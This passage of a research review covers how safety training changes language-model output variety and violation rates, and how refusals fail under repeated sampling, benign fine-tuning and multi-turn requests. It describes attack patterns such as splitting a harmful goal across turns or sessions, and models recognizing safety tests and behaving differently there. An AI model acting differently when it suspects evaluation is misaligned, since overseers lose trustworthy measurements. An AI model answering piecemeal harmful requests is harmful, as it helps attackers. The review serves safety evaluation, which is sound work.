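Both lines that went through SFT and DPO ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety, but the Think line lost more of it during SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues think the larger loss during SFT occurred because the Think line's SFT examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct line's came from a wider range of sources. They recommend using answers from several models when variety matters.

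The Instruct line's 38% is a net figure because its SFT stage started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost most of its variety, and training on the broader examples restored a median of 40% of the loss. SFT can therefore also increase variety. The two lines differ in more than the number of sources, so the comparison suggests that the data matter but does not isolate their effect.

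The small gain in the Think line's final stage is consistent with the formula. This stage had no KL penalty, and many of its rewards depended only on whether an answer was correct. If every correct answer earns the same reward, the objective does not favor one over another. But the Instruct line became less varied after the same kind of training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the final stage removed 37% of the base model's variety.

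#### Different words, same meaning

Whether output variety appears to rise or fall after training can depend on the score used. On a story-writing task, the Think line's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model told more similar stories in more varied language.

Karouzos and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. A set of 16 answers scores 1 if all are identical, 2 if half repeat one answer and half repeat an unrelated one, and 16 if all are unrelated. The average fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final models. The Vendi score is easier to understand than the distance score, but it uses the same embeddings, so it does not independently confirm the result.

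#### The effect of the format

Some of the loss may come from the chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on the same tasks, once with the full template and once with only the instruction. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, embedding distance for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.18 with the template and 0.37 without it.

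As with violation rates, the chat template complicates comparisons with a base model, which usually receives plain text. The template could cause part of the apparent loss of variety during SFT.

The Think models reason before they answer, which could also reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the models skip the reasoning, and concluded that variety did not recover. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summarization. When the final model summarized Reddit posts without reasoning, its embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries.

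### Fewer wrong answers or fewer good ones

A model that stops making mistakes becomes less varied, since there are many ways to be wrong. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a narrowing of the good answers on six tasks that a program can mark. They calculated embedding distance for all 16 answers to a prompt, D_all, and again for the correct ones only, D_correct. The share of the loss that reflects narrower correct answers is

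(fall in D_correct) / (fall in D_all)

If training lowers D_all from 0.30 to 0.12 and D_correct from 0.20 to 0.11, the drops are 0.18 and 0.09. Half of the loss therefore comes from correct answers becoming less varied, and the researchers attribute the other half to the removal of wrong answers.

The actual shares varied widely:

| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
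| IFEval (instructions with a checkable format) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, almost all of the loss of variety came from removing programs that did not work, which is what developers want. On IFEval, most of it came from giving fewer kinds of correct answer. A single figure for lost variety is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has lost anything useful.

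Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so this method does not work for them. On PRISM, a collection of questions about values and controversial subjects, the Think line lost 78% of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues warn that their scores cannot show which points of view disappeared. A model could lose variety while still presenting both sides of an issue in every answer.

The same distinction matters for harmful requests, though the study did not include any. A model might comply with a harmful request half the time and refuse the other half. If two refusals have an embedding distance of 0.1, two compliant answers also have a distance of 0.1, and a refusal and a compliant answer have a distance of 0.8, the average distance between two answers is about 0.45. Training the model either to always refuse or to always comply would lower that average to 0.1. Researchers would therefore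 need to know which answers had disappeared to tell whether the loss of variety made the model safer.

### Variety and violations in the same models

Researchers have measured both output variety and violation rates at each stage of OLMo 3's training. Both fell during SFT, which is consistent with a trade-off between variety and safety. The DPO results do not fit that trade-off, because the Instruct line lost another 23% of the base model's variety while the violation rates that Latif and colleagues measured rose on SORRY-Bench and, more clearly, on AILuminate.

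Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. After SFT, the Think model was less varied than the Instruct model but had higher violation rates on both benchmarks. The RL-Zero model trained on instruction following kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, yet its violation rate on SORRY-Bench was about a quarter of the base model's. However, it kept only 55% of that variety on one set of open-ended instructions, and some of its "safe" answers may have been confused.

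These comparisons combine two separate studies, so they cannot show that one change caused the other. The variety study sampled 16 answers to ordinary prompts, while the safety study took one answer to each harmful prompt, without randomness. The Instruct line's loss during DPO was also uneven, as these embedding distances show:

| Task | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 |
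| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 0.239 | 0.218 | 0.068 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 |
| Difficult user requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.129 | 0.122 |

DPO removed about half of the base model's variety on news summaries but only 2% on user requests, which are probably more like the prompts in a safety benchmark. Answers to harmful requests may therefore have lost much less than 23% of their variety, or even become more varied if the model began to comply with some requests that it had always refused. The figures are good evidence that losing variety does not always make a model safer, but they do not show how variety and safety are related on harmful requests.

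### More good answers, but more repetition among them

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, object that variety is worth little if the answers are bad, since random text is extremely varied. They propose counting only answers that are both good and different from one another. In its simplest form, their score is

(number of different valid answers) / (number of answers sampled)

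They tested this on 108 open-ended programming tasks, sampling 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same results on all the inputs, even if their code differed. For 100 story prompts, a language model judged the stories' quality and similarity.

By this measure, preference-tuned models did better than SFT models from the same family on both programs and stories. The gain was largest for models trained with reinforcement learning. For programs, the gain from DPO alone could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

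This does not mean that the good answers themselves became more varied. When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models. They came out ahead because they produced so many more valid programs. An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| | SFT | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Programs sampled | 32 | 32 |
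| Valid programs | 12 | 28 |
| Different valid programs | 9 | 14 |
| **Different valid programs, share of all samples** | 28% | 44% |
| **Different valid programs, share of valid ones** | 75% | 50% |

Someone who wants a list of usable ideas would be better off with the preference-tuned model, even though half of its valid programs are repeats. A larger set also tends to contain more repeats by chance, so the researchers used a score based on pairs of programs for their main comparisons. However, that score counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so it does not measure variety among valid programs alone.

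The result matches the OLMo 3 study's findings that some lost variety comes from removing bad answers, and that the remaining good answers can still become more alike. The conclusion that "preference training reduces variety" is therefore too broad unless it specifies which answers are counted.

### Recovering variety

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, but this makes every token more random, and errors accumulate until the text stops making sense. Slocum and colleagues instead change the training objective. The KL penalty combines two terms, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model's answers close to what the SFT model would write. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight:

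maximize E[r(y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_SFT)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when probability is spread over more of them. H(π, π_SFT) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives answers that are unlikely under the SFT model. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. For two answers that are equally likely under the SFT model, the trained model's odds are now (p/(1 − p))^(1/α). If 80% of raters prefer one answer, α = 0.1 gives odds of about a million to one, α = 0.5 gives 16 to 1, and α = 1 gives 4 to 1, which matches the raters' 80% and 20%.

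The researchers trained a Mistral model with this method and compared it with a DPO model sampled at different temperatures, using three scores for quality and three for variety. In all nine pairings of a quality score with a variety score, their method gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature. In six of the nine, it did better than every sampling method they tried. Increasing variety far enough still reduced quality.

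Sun and colleagues add a reward for novelty to ordinary RLHF. A small network predicts the model's next internal state, and the model receives the prediction error as a bonus when it picks a token other than its most likely one. As the network learns, familiar choices become more predictable and their bonus shrinks. On Reddit summaries, the method recovered about 37% of the distinct word sequences that Gemma-2B had lost during RLHF and 18% of the lost embedding distance. For the larger Gemma-7B, it recovered about 8% and 6%.

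Reward scores did not fall for either model, but the reward model that produced them also guided the training, so quality could have declined in ways it does not detect. The method scored higher than ordinary RLHF on MT-Bench, a separate set of questions graded by GPT-4, which is better evidence that quality held up.

Neither method's quality scores include a violation rate. Restoring variety on every request could be dangerous. If 20% of raters preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 could give that answer 20% of the time, while the ordinary objective with β = 0.1 would almost eliminate it. Developers would want variety in stories and in answers to contested questions, but not in whether the model refuses to help build a weapon.

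Dierking and colleagues propose a method that allows for this difference. The developer chooses the prompts on which several views should appear and sets how often to express each one, for example half the time. Training then maximizes the reward while keeping the model's answers to those prompts close to the chosen proportions. In their experiments, this raised the reward on one cultural value while moving the model's answers on another closer to the target. The result depends on how well a language model can identify the view in each answer during training.

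## Repeated sampling and rare violations

Most benchmarks take one answer per prompt, while a deployed model may receive similar requests thousands of times and give different answers. One answer per prompt is enough to estimate the average violation rate, but it does not show whether a few prompts always produce violations or many prompts produce them occasionally.

### Two models with the same 4% rate

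Suppose two models each have an average violation rate of 4%. The first has a 4% chance of producing a violation on every prompt, while the second always produces a violation on 4% of prompts and never does on the rest. A test with one answer per prompt would give both models a rate of about 4%.

Taking more answers separates them. If pᵢ is the violation rate for prompt i alone, the expected share of prompts with at least one violation in k independent answers is

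S(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k ]

With 16 answers per prompt, the share for the evenly spread model is 1 − 0.96¹⁶, or 48%. For the concentrated model it stays at 4%. The table adds a model between the two:

| Answers per prompt | Every prompt fails 4% of the time | 10% of prompts fail 40% of the time | 4% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 16 | 48% | 10% | 4% |
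| 100 | 98% | 10% | 4% |

Neither extreme is safer in every respect. If a million requests like those in the benchmark were each made once, either model would produce about 40,000 violations. Someone who kept repeating any request would eventually get a violation from the evenly spread model. The concentrated model would refuse most requests however often they were repeated, but it would fulfill a few on the first attempt, and testers could find those few more easily.

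When a model's answers to a prompt are all alike, either all of them break the rule or none does, so violations are concentrated in fewer prompts. Preference training often makes answers more alike. It could therefore reduce the share of prompts with at least one violation in 16 answers from 48% to 4%, which would look like a large safety improvement, without changing the average violation rate.

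*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. All ten answers had similar wording for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one. Preference training may not be the main cause, since *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were already very similar after SFT. Neither result concerns harmful requests.

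### Ten thousand answers per prompt

Tests on harmful requests suggest that real models fall between the two extremes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plain harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They generated one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and then 10,000 random samples at temperature 1.0. A trained classifier judged the answers.

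| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy answer | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |

OLMo 3's violations all came from 18% of the prompts, while the other 82% produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. If every prompt had failed even 0.1% of the time, almost all of them would have produced at least one. About 55 prompts with a safe greedy answer still produced a harmful one at some point. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B had the same violation rate on the greedy test but were ten points apart after repeated sampling.

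Judge errors also accumulate in such a test. A classifier that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of prompts even if the model never broke the rule. The classifier used in the test must have made few such errors on OLMo 3's refusals, but it may have made more on other models' answers.

Because so much sampling is expensive, Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper method based on importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample K answers from the altered model and correct for the alteration. The estimated violation rate for prompt x is

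(1/K) Σₖ [ p(yₖ|x) / q(yₖ|x) ] · h(x, yₖ)

where p and q are the probabilities of answer yₖ under the original and altered models, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model therefore counts as a thousandth of a violation. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers cannot use it on most commercial systems.

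### Random seeds and temperature

Inconsistent refusals also appear with far fewer samples. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released December 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A seed fixes the random choices in sampling, so changing it can change the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

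Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model, and the average was 24.9%. For many of these prompts, the model only alternated between refusing and giving a hedged, partial answer. The average falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Some of the remaining inconsistency came from the judge, which gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical answers from Qwen 2.5.

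Full compliance was fairly concentrated. It occurred at least once in 454 combinations of model and prompt, about 13% of the total. In at least half of those, a user would need two attempts or fewer on average to get it. Twenty answers per combination are too few to find the rarest violations, so full compliance is probably less concentrated than it appears here.

Higher temperatures made the labels less consistent. Across the five seeds, an average of 7.8% of prompts changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The changes at temperature 0 came partly from the judge and probably also from small differences in GPU arithmetic. Yet the full compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, perhaps because some answers were less coherent. An average rate can therefore stay low while a model becomes less predictable on individual prompts.

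#### How many answers to take

Larsen recommends sampling at least three answers per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for deployment decisions. This advice is based on results from Llama 3.1 8B, where one answer matched the most common label among all 20 answers 92.5% of the time, three matched it 95.1% of the time, and ten matched it 97.8% of the time. The number needed depends on temperature. At temperature 0, one answer was enough, matching the most common label 98.7% of the time, but at temperature 1.0 even three answers matched it only 94.8% of the time.

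These numbers are suitable for finding a model's usual response, not its rare violations. If a model refuses 19 times and complies once, the most common label is refusal, and a test that misses the one violation counts as correct. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation on a prompt with violation rate p, a tester needs

k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

answers. That is 59 answers for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

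Sampling several answers per prompt can also make a comparison between models more reliable. Latif and colleagues compared one retrained version of VibeThinker-3B with the original. The retrained model's violation rate was 3.0 points higher in one greedy test and 5.5 points lower in another with the same recorded settings. With eight sampled answers per prompt, the difference was 0.2 points.

### The OLMo 3 temperature test

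The temperature test that Latif and colleagues ran on the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B Instruct took one answer per prompt and excluded the least likely tokens at every setting. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge labeled as violations:

| Temperature | SORRY-Bench, Haiku | SORRY-Bench, own judge | AILuminate, Haiku | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
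| 0.3 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 4.2 |
| 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 |

The violation rate, as labeled by Haiku, changed little up to temperature 1.0, then rose at 1.3 to 8.3% on SORRY-Bench and 14.1% on AILuminate. That increase is uncertain, because the rate fell from 15.6% to 5.7% when labeled by SORRY-Bench's own judge. Some of the text at 1.3 may already have been garbled, and judges differ in how they label such text. The text at 1.6 was incoherent, so the violation rates there are weak evidence about safety.

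The flat rates at ordinary temperatures do not show that the model gave consistent answers, since different prompts could have failed at each setting. Broadwater (2026, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*) repeatedly sampled four other models. Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, average failure rates were also fairly stable for three of them, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to 3%. Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers at temperature 0 were gibberish, so the model may have become more coherent rather than safer.

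Newer sampling methods keep text readable at much higher temperatures, which makes repeated attempts more of a concern. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at temperature 2.0 on prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding. On average, 91.9% of single samples were still refusals. But when the models answered each prompt ten times, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Some of these prompts were harmless, so not all of those answers were violations.

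Howard and colleagues show that a model can keep its refusals consistent across samples without losing variety in its other answers. Their method starts each answer with greedy decoding and checks whether it opens like a refusal. If it does, the model completes the refusal; otherwise, it discards the text and samples normally. A short check usually works because refusals begin so similarly. On one benchmark, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals of harmful requests began with the same four words. When each prompt was sampled ten times, the method cut the share of refused prompts that also received another kind of answer to between 1.5% and 11.9%. It does not help with harmful requests that the model fulfills under greedy decoding.

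### When a test finds no violations

A model that produces no violations on a benchmark may still have a violation rate above zero. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three because ln(0.05) is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to doctors when some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

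SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts, so a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, or 6,800 violations per million comparable requests. (The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of about 0.9%.) Larger tests can rule out lower rates:

| Answers without a violation | Upper limit on the rate | Violations per million comparable requests |
|---|---|---|
| 440 | 0.68% | 6,800 |
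| 1,200 | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 250 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. They hold only if the judge catches every violation. If it missed 30% of them, the limit for 440 prompts would rise to about 1%.

The limit is much weaker for a single type of harm. Drug-safety researchers apply the rule to subgroups of patients, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, and it also works for categories of harmful request. SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts in each category, so a category with no violations still has an upper limit of 26% under the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few prompts.

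Sampling more answers to the same prompts gives a tighter limit on the violation rate for those prompts, but not for new ones. If a model gives 16 answers to each of 440 prompts and none of the 7,040 answers is a violation, the upper limit on the average rate for those prompts is about 0.04%. If violations are concentrated in a few requests that the benchmark omits, more sampling will not reveal them.

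### From benchmark prompts to real use

Broadwater calculates the expected number of incidents by multiplying the violation rate by the number of requests. At temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B would produce 5,361 harmful answers per 100,000 requests like those in the test, compared with 1,262 for GPT-OSS-20B. If every answer that fails to refuse also counts as an incident, the figures are 19,504 and 1,715, and the ratio between the models rises from about 4 to about 11. Both estimates are based on only 90 different prompts, each answered 100 times by each model. Correlated failures would make the actual number of incidents harder to predict without changing the expected total.

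The harder problem is that benchmark prompts are not a random sample of what people ask. Researchers choose harmful prompts and often spread them evenly across categories, while most real requests are harmless and some kinds of harm are much more common than others. If one real request in 1,000 resembled a SORRY-Bench prompt, the limit of 6,800 violations per million comparable requests would become about 7 per million requests overall. But a fixed set of single prompts does not capture how people who want harmful answers can repeat a request, keep using whatever works and continue over several turns. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning can also change its violation rate, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

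Researchers can try to predict failures beyond the size of their tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest per-prompt rate in a set of requests grows predictably as the set gets larger. They used this pattern to forecast unwanted behavior for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a violation rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

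1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one request in 10,000 has a violation rate above 50%, a test of 100 requests has about a 1% chance of including such a request, while a million real requests would almost certainly include one.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the highest rates among the other 70% fairly accurately. The random split probably put different wordings of the same request in both groups, which would make prediction easier than it would be for unfamiliar requests. Angell and colleagues suggest modeling the prompts that ordinary users send and estimating violation rates on those instead of on fixed test sets.

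## Evidence from released models

Commercial developers test a new model before releasing it and publish many of the results in a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. These results describe the models people use, but they usually compare one finished model with earlier finished models.

### Violation rates in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model sold in two forms. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted organizations. Anthropic tested the model on harmful and harmless prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas. An answer to a harmful prompt passes if it does not facilitate the requested harm, so a safe partial answer can pass. Subtracting the pass rates from 100% gives these violation rates:

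| Model | Violations, no system prompt | Violations, claude.ai | False refusals, no system prompt | False refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | – | 0.03% | – |

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, Fable 5.1 also receives the company's system prompt, which reduced its violation rate by a factor of about 11 without further training.

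The table includes no base model or SFT checkpoint, so it cannot show what any stage of training contributed. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards, which would be a closer baseline. It used that version to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, but left it out of this comparison.

Anthropic does not name the grader in its description of the test, but it calls the grading deliberately conservative. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail. In one, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. The violation rate would be lower if the grading rule allowed such advice.

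Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports similar results. The model rarely refused harmless requests, but its harmless response rate was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental-health and self-harm tests for that model measure only whether an answer violated the company's policy. He objects that this leaves out whether the answer helped or harmed the user. Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 4, like Anthropic's cards, compare new models with earlier releases.

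Chat violation rates are also weak evidence of how models behave as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. Without production safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 96 of 112 malicious computer-use tasks (85.7%). In a coding test, it refused 90.3% of malicious requests and completed 98.4% of legitimate ones. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often but refused malicious requests least often.

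### Comparing one release with the next

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's violation rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than that of Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release. With the claude.ai system prompt, it was 1.0 point lower. Random variation probably does not explain the 1.7-point difference, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model, differed by only 0.15 points on the same test.

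As with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, neither difference isolates the effect of RLHF, because the two models may also differ in size, pretraining data and SFT examples. The claude.ai rates also reflect the instructions, which Anthropic revised shortly before launch to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective. For these tests, Anthropic switched off filters that give customers further protection. When one of those filters blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead, so a violation rate for the whole product could include another model's answers.

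The tests also change between releases. Anthropic updates the figures for earlier models in each card, so rates from the same card are easier to compare than rates from different ones. For example, different versions of the test produced the harmless response rates of 98.76% reported for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025 and 94.67% for Fable 5.1, so the more than fourfold difference in violation rates may partly reflect changes to the test. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists several changes made after the Opus 4.1 report, including a new category for illegal and controlled substances. That subject accounts for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. If a new category made up a sixteenth of the prompts and had a 30% violation rate, it alone would add about 1.9 percentage points to the overall violation rate.

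### After customers fine-tune a model

A violation rate can also become outdated when a customer fine-tunes the model for a particular task. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using only harmless data. The five datasets were two sets of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly) and one set each of coding instructions, mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Each training run used 1,600 examples. Most runs used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

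The researchers then sent each model 288 harmful requests, and a language model judged whether the answers complied. In 84 of the 138 versions, the compliance rate had risen by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca, it began to write a plan, but after training on mathematics problems it still refused.

These are the results for some of the models:

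| Model and method | Compliance before | Versions with a rise of at least 10 points | Compliance in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights trained | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 54–84% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, LoRA | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |
| Gemma 3 12B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| Ministral 8B, LoRA | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |

The rate before fine-tuning poorly predicted how well a model's refusals would last. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both started at 0.7%, but Llama became much more compliant. Gemma 3 12B started at ten times their rate, yet fewer of its versions got substantially worse.

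The effect depended heavily on the type of data. Among the seven models other than Qwen3-30B-A3B, training on Alpaca with LoRA weakened refusals in all 21 runs, with a median rise of 22 points. Training on the mathematics problems weakened refusals in only one model, OLMo 2 13B, and training on the medical questions did so in none. Even runs that used the same model and data but different random seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A customer therefore cannot rely on the developer's published rate, or even on a test of an earlier run with the same data.

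#### Why the refusals weakened

The models might have stopped refusing because they could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To check this, Cao and colleagues trained a probe on each original model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, in this case to score how harmful a request looks. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions and measured how far apart its scores were:

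d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

At the last token of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests was 97% to 113% of its original size in every fine-tuned version, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the median was 38% for the versions with weakened refusals and 87% for the others. Harmful requests looked more like harmless ones at that point than they had before fine-tuning, while harmless requests looked the same.

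The information needed to recognize harm was therefore still present, but it had less influence on whether the model refused. A probe cannot prove that the model uses the information it detects, but the link with behavior was strong across all 138 versions. The more compliance had risen, the less separation remained just before the answer (a rank correlation of −0.87).

A violation rate does not show whether a model has lost this information or stopped acting on it, and the two problems may need different repairs. The study covers open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. A company that hosts a fine-tuned model can still filter its answers. The study also does not show whether refusals learned through preference training are more fragile than those learned through SFT, because the original models had been through both kinds of training or similar mixtures.

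### Harm across a conversation

Someone who wants help with a harmful project can ask for it in pieces. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) gives the example of a user who plans to introduce particular teenagers to drugs. The user first asks what makes a teenager vulnerable, then asks for an invented friend who would appeal to that teenager, and finally asks how the friend could bring up drugs.

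Their benchmark, HarmAmp, turns harmful requests from existing datasets into plans with an average of about four steps. A language model plays the user, following the plan and adapting to each reply. The researchers tested three models on 132 malicious scenarios, once with the whole goal in a single request and once as a conversation:

| Model | Harm score, one request | Harm score, conversation |
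|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

A conversation gives a model several chances to fail, but this explains only a small part of the increase. If each of four turns independently carried the same risk as the single request, the rate would be about 34% for Llama and 3% for Qwen3-4B. Splitting the goal across turns seems to make each request harder to recognize as harmful.

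The gap is probably larger here than it would be for harmful requests in general. Guo and colleagues kept or rewrote scenarios so that each needed at least three stages of work and substantial help from a model. The users were also simulated, so the scores show what a persistent user could obtain but not how often real people try.

Anthropic's own tests show a similar difference. In its conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who follows a script written by policy experts. These are the pass rates for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1:

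| Topic | One request, no system prompt | Conversation, no system prompt | Conversation, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Elections | 99.7% | 90% | 88% |

The two kinds of test have different standards. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, according to a rubric for that topic, so the 60% does not mean that the model facilitated self-harm in 40% of conversations. The figure also has a margin of 14 points either way. But Anthropic's reviewers found a weakness specific to longer exchanges. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

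Even a test of whole conversations can miss a harmful project split across several of them. In ten sessions, outside testers tried to build a cyberattack with Fable 5.1 without revealing the target or the overall goal. Six sessions produced no working attack. The other four succeeded only with help from a second, less capable model. In three of those four, the second model assembled the attack from generic, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had written. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results by themselves, so the sessions are weak evidence that Fable 5.1 added to the danger, but they show that acceptable answers can together contribute to a harmful result.

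### Whether models recognize tests

A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Anthropic looks for this in its automated behavioral audits, which place a model in various simulated situations. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice.

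Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and argues that the company gives little or no estimate of how recognizing an evaluation changed the model's behavior. Recognition might make a model refuse a request it would otherwise fulfill, or fulfill one it would otherwise refuse if it treats the request as having no real consequences.

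A simple calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of the test prompts, never breaks the rule on those, and would otherwise have failed on them as often as on the rest. If the measured violation rate is m, the rate when the model recognizes no prompts is

m / (1 − a)

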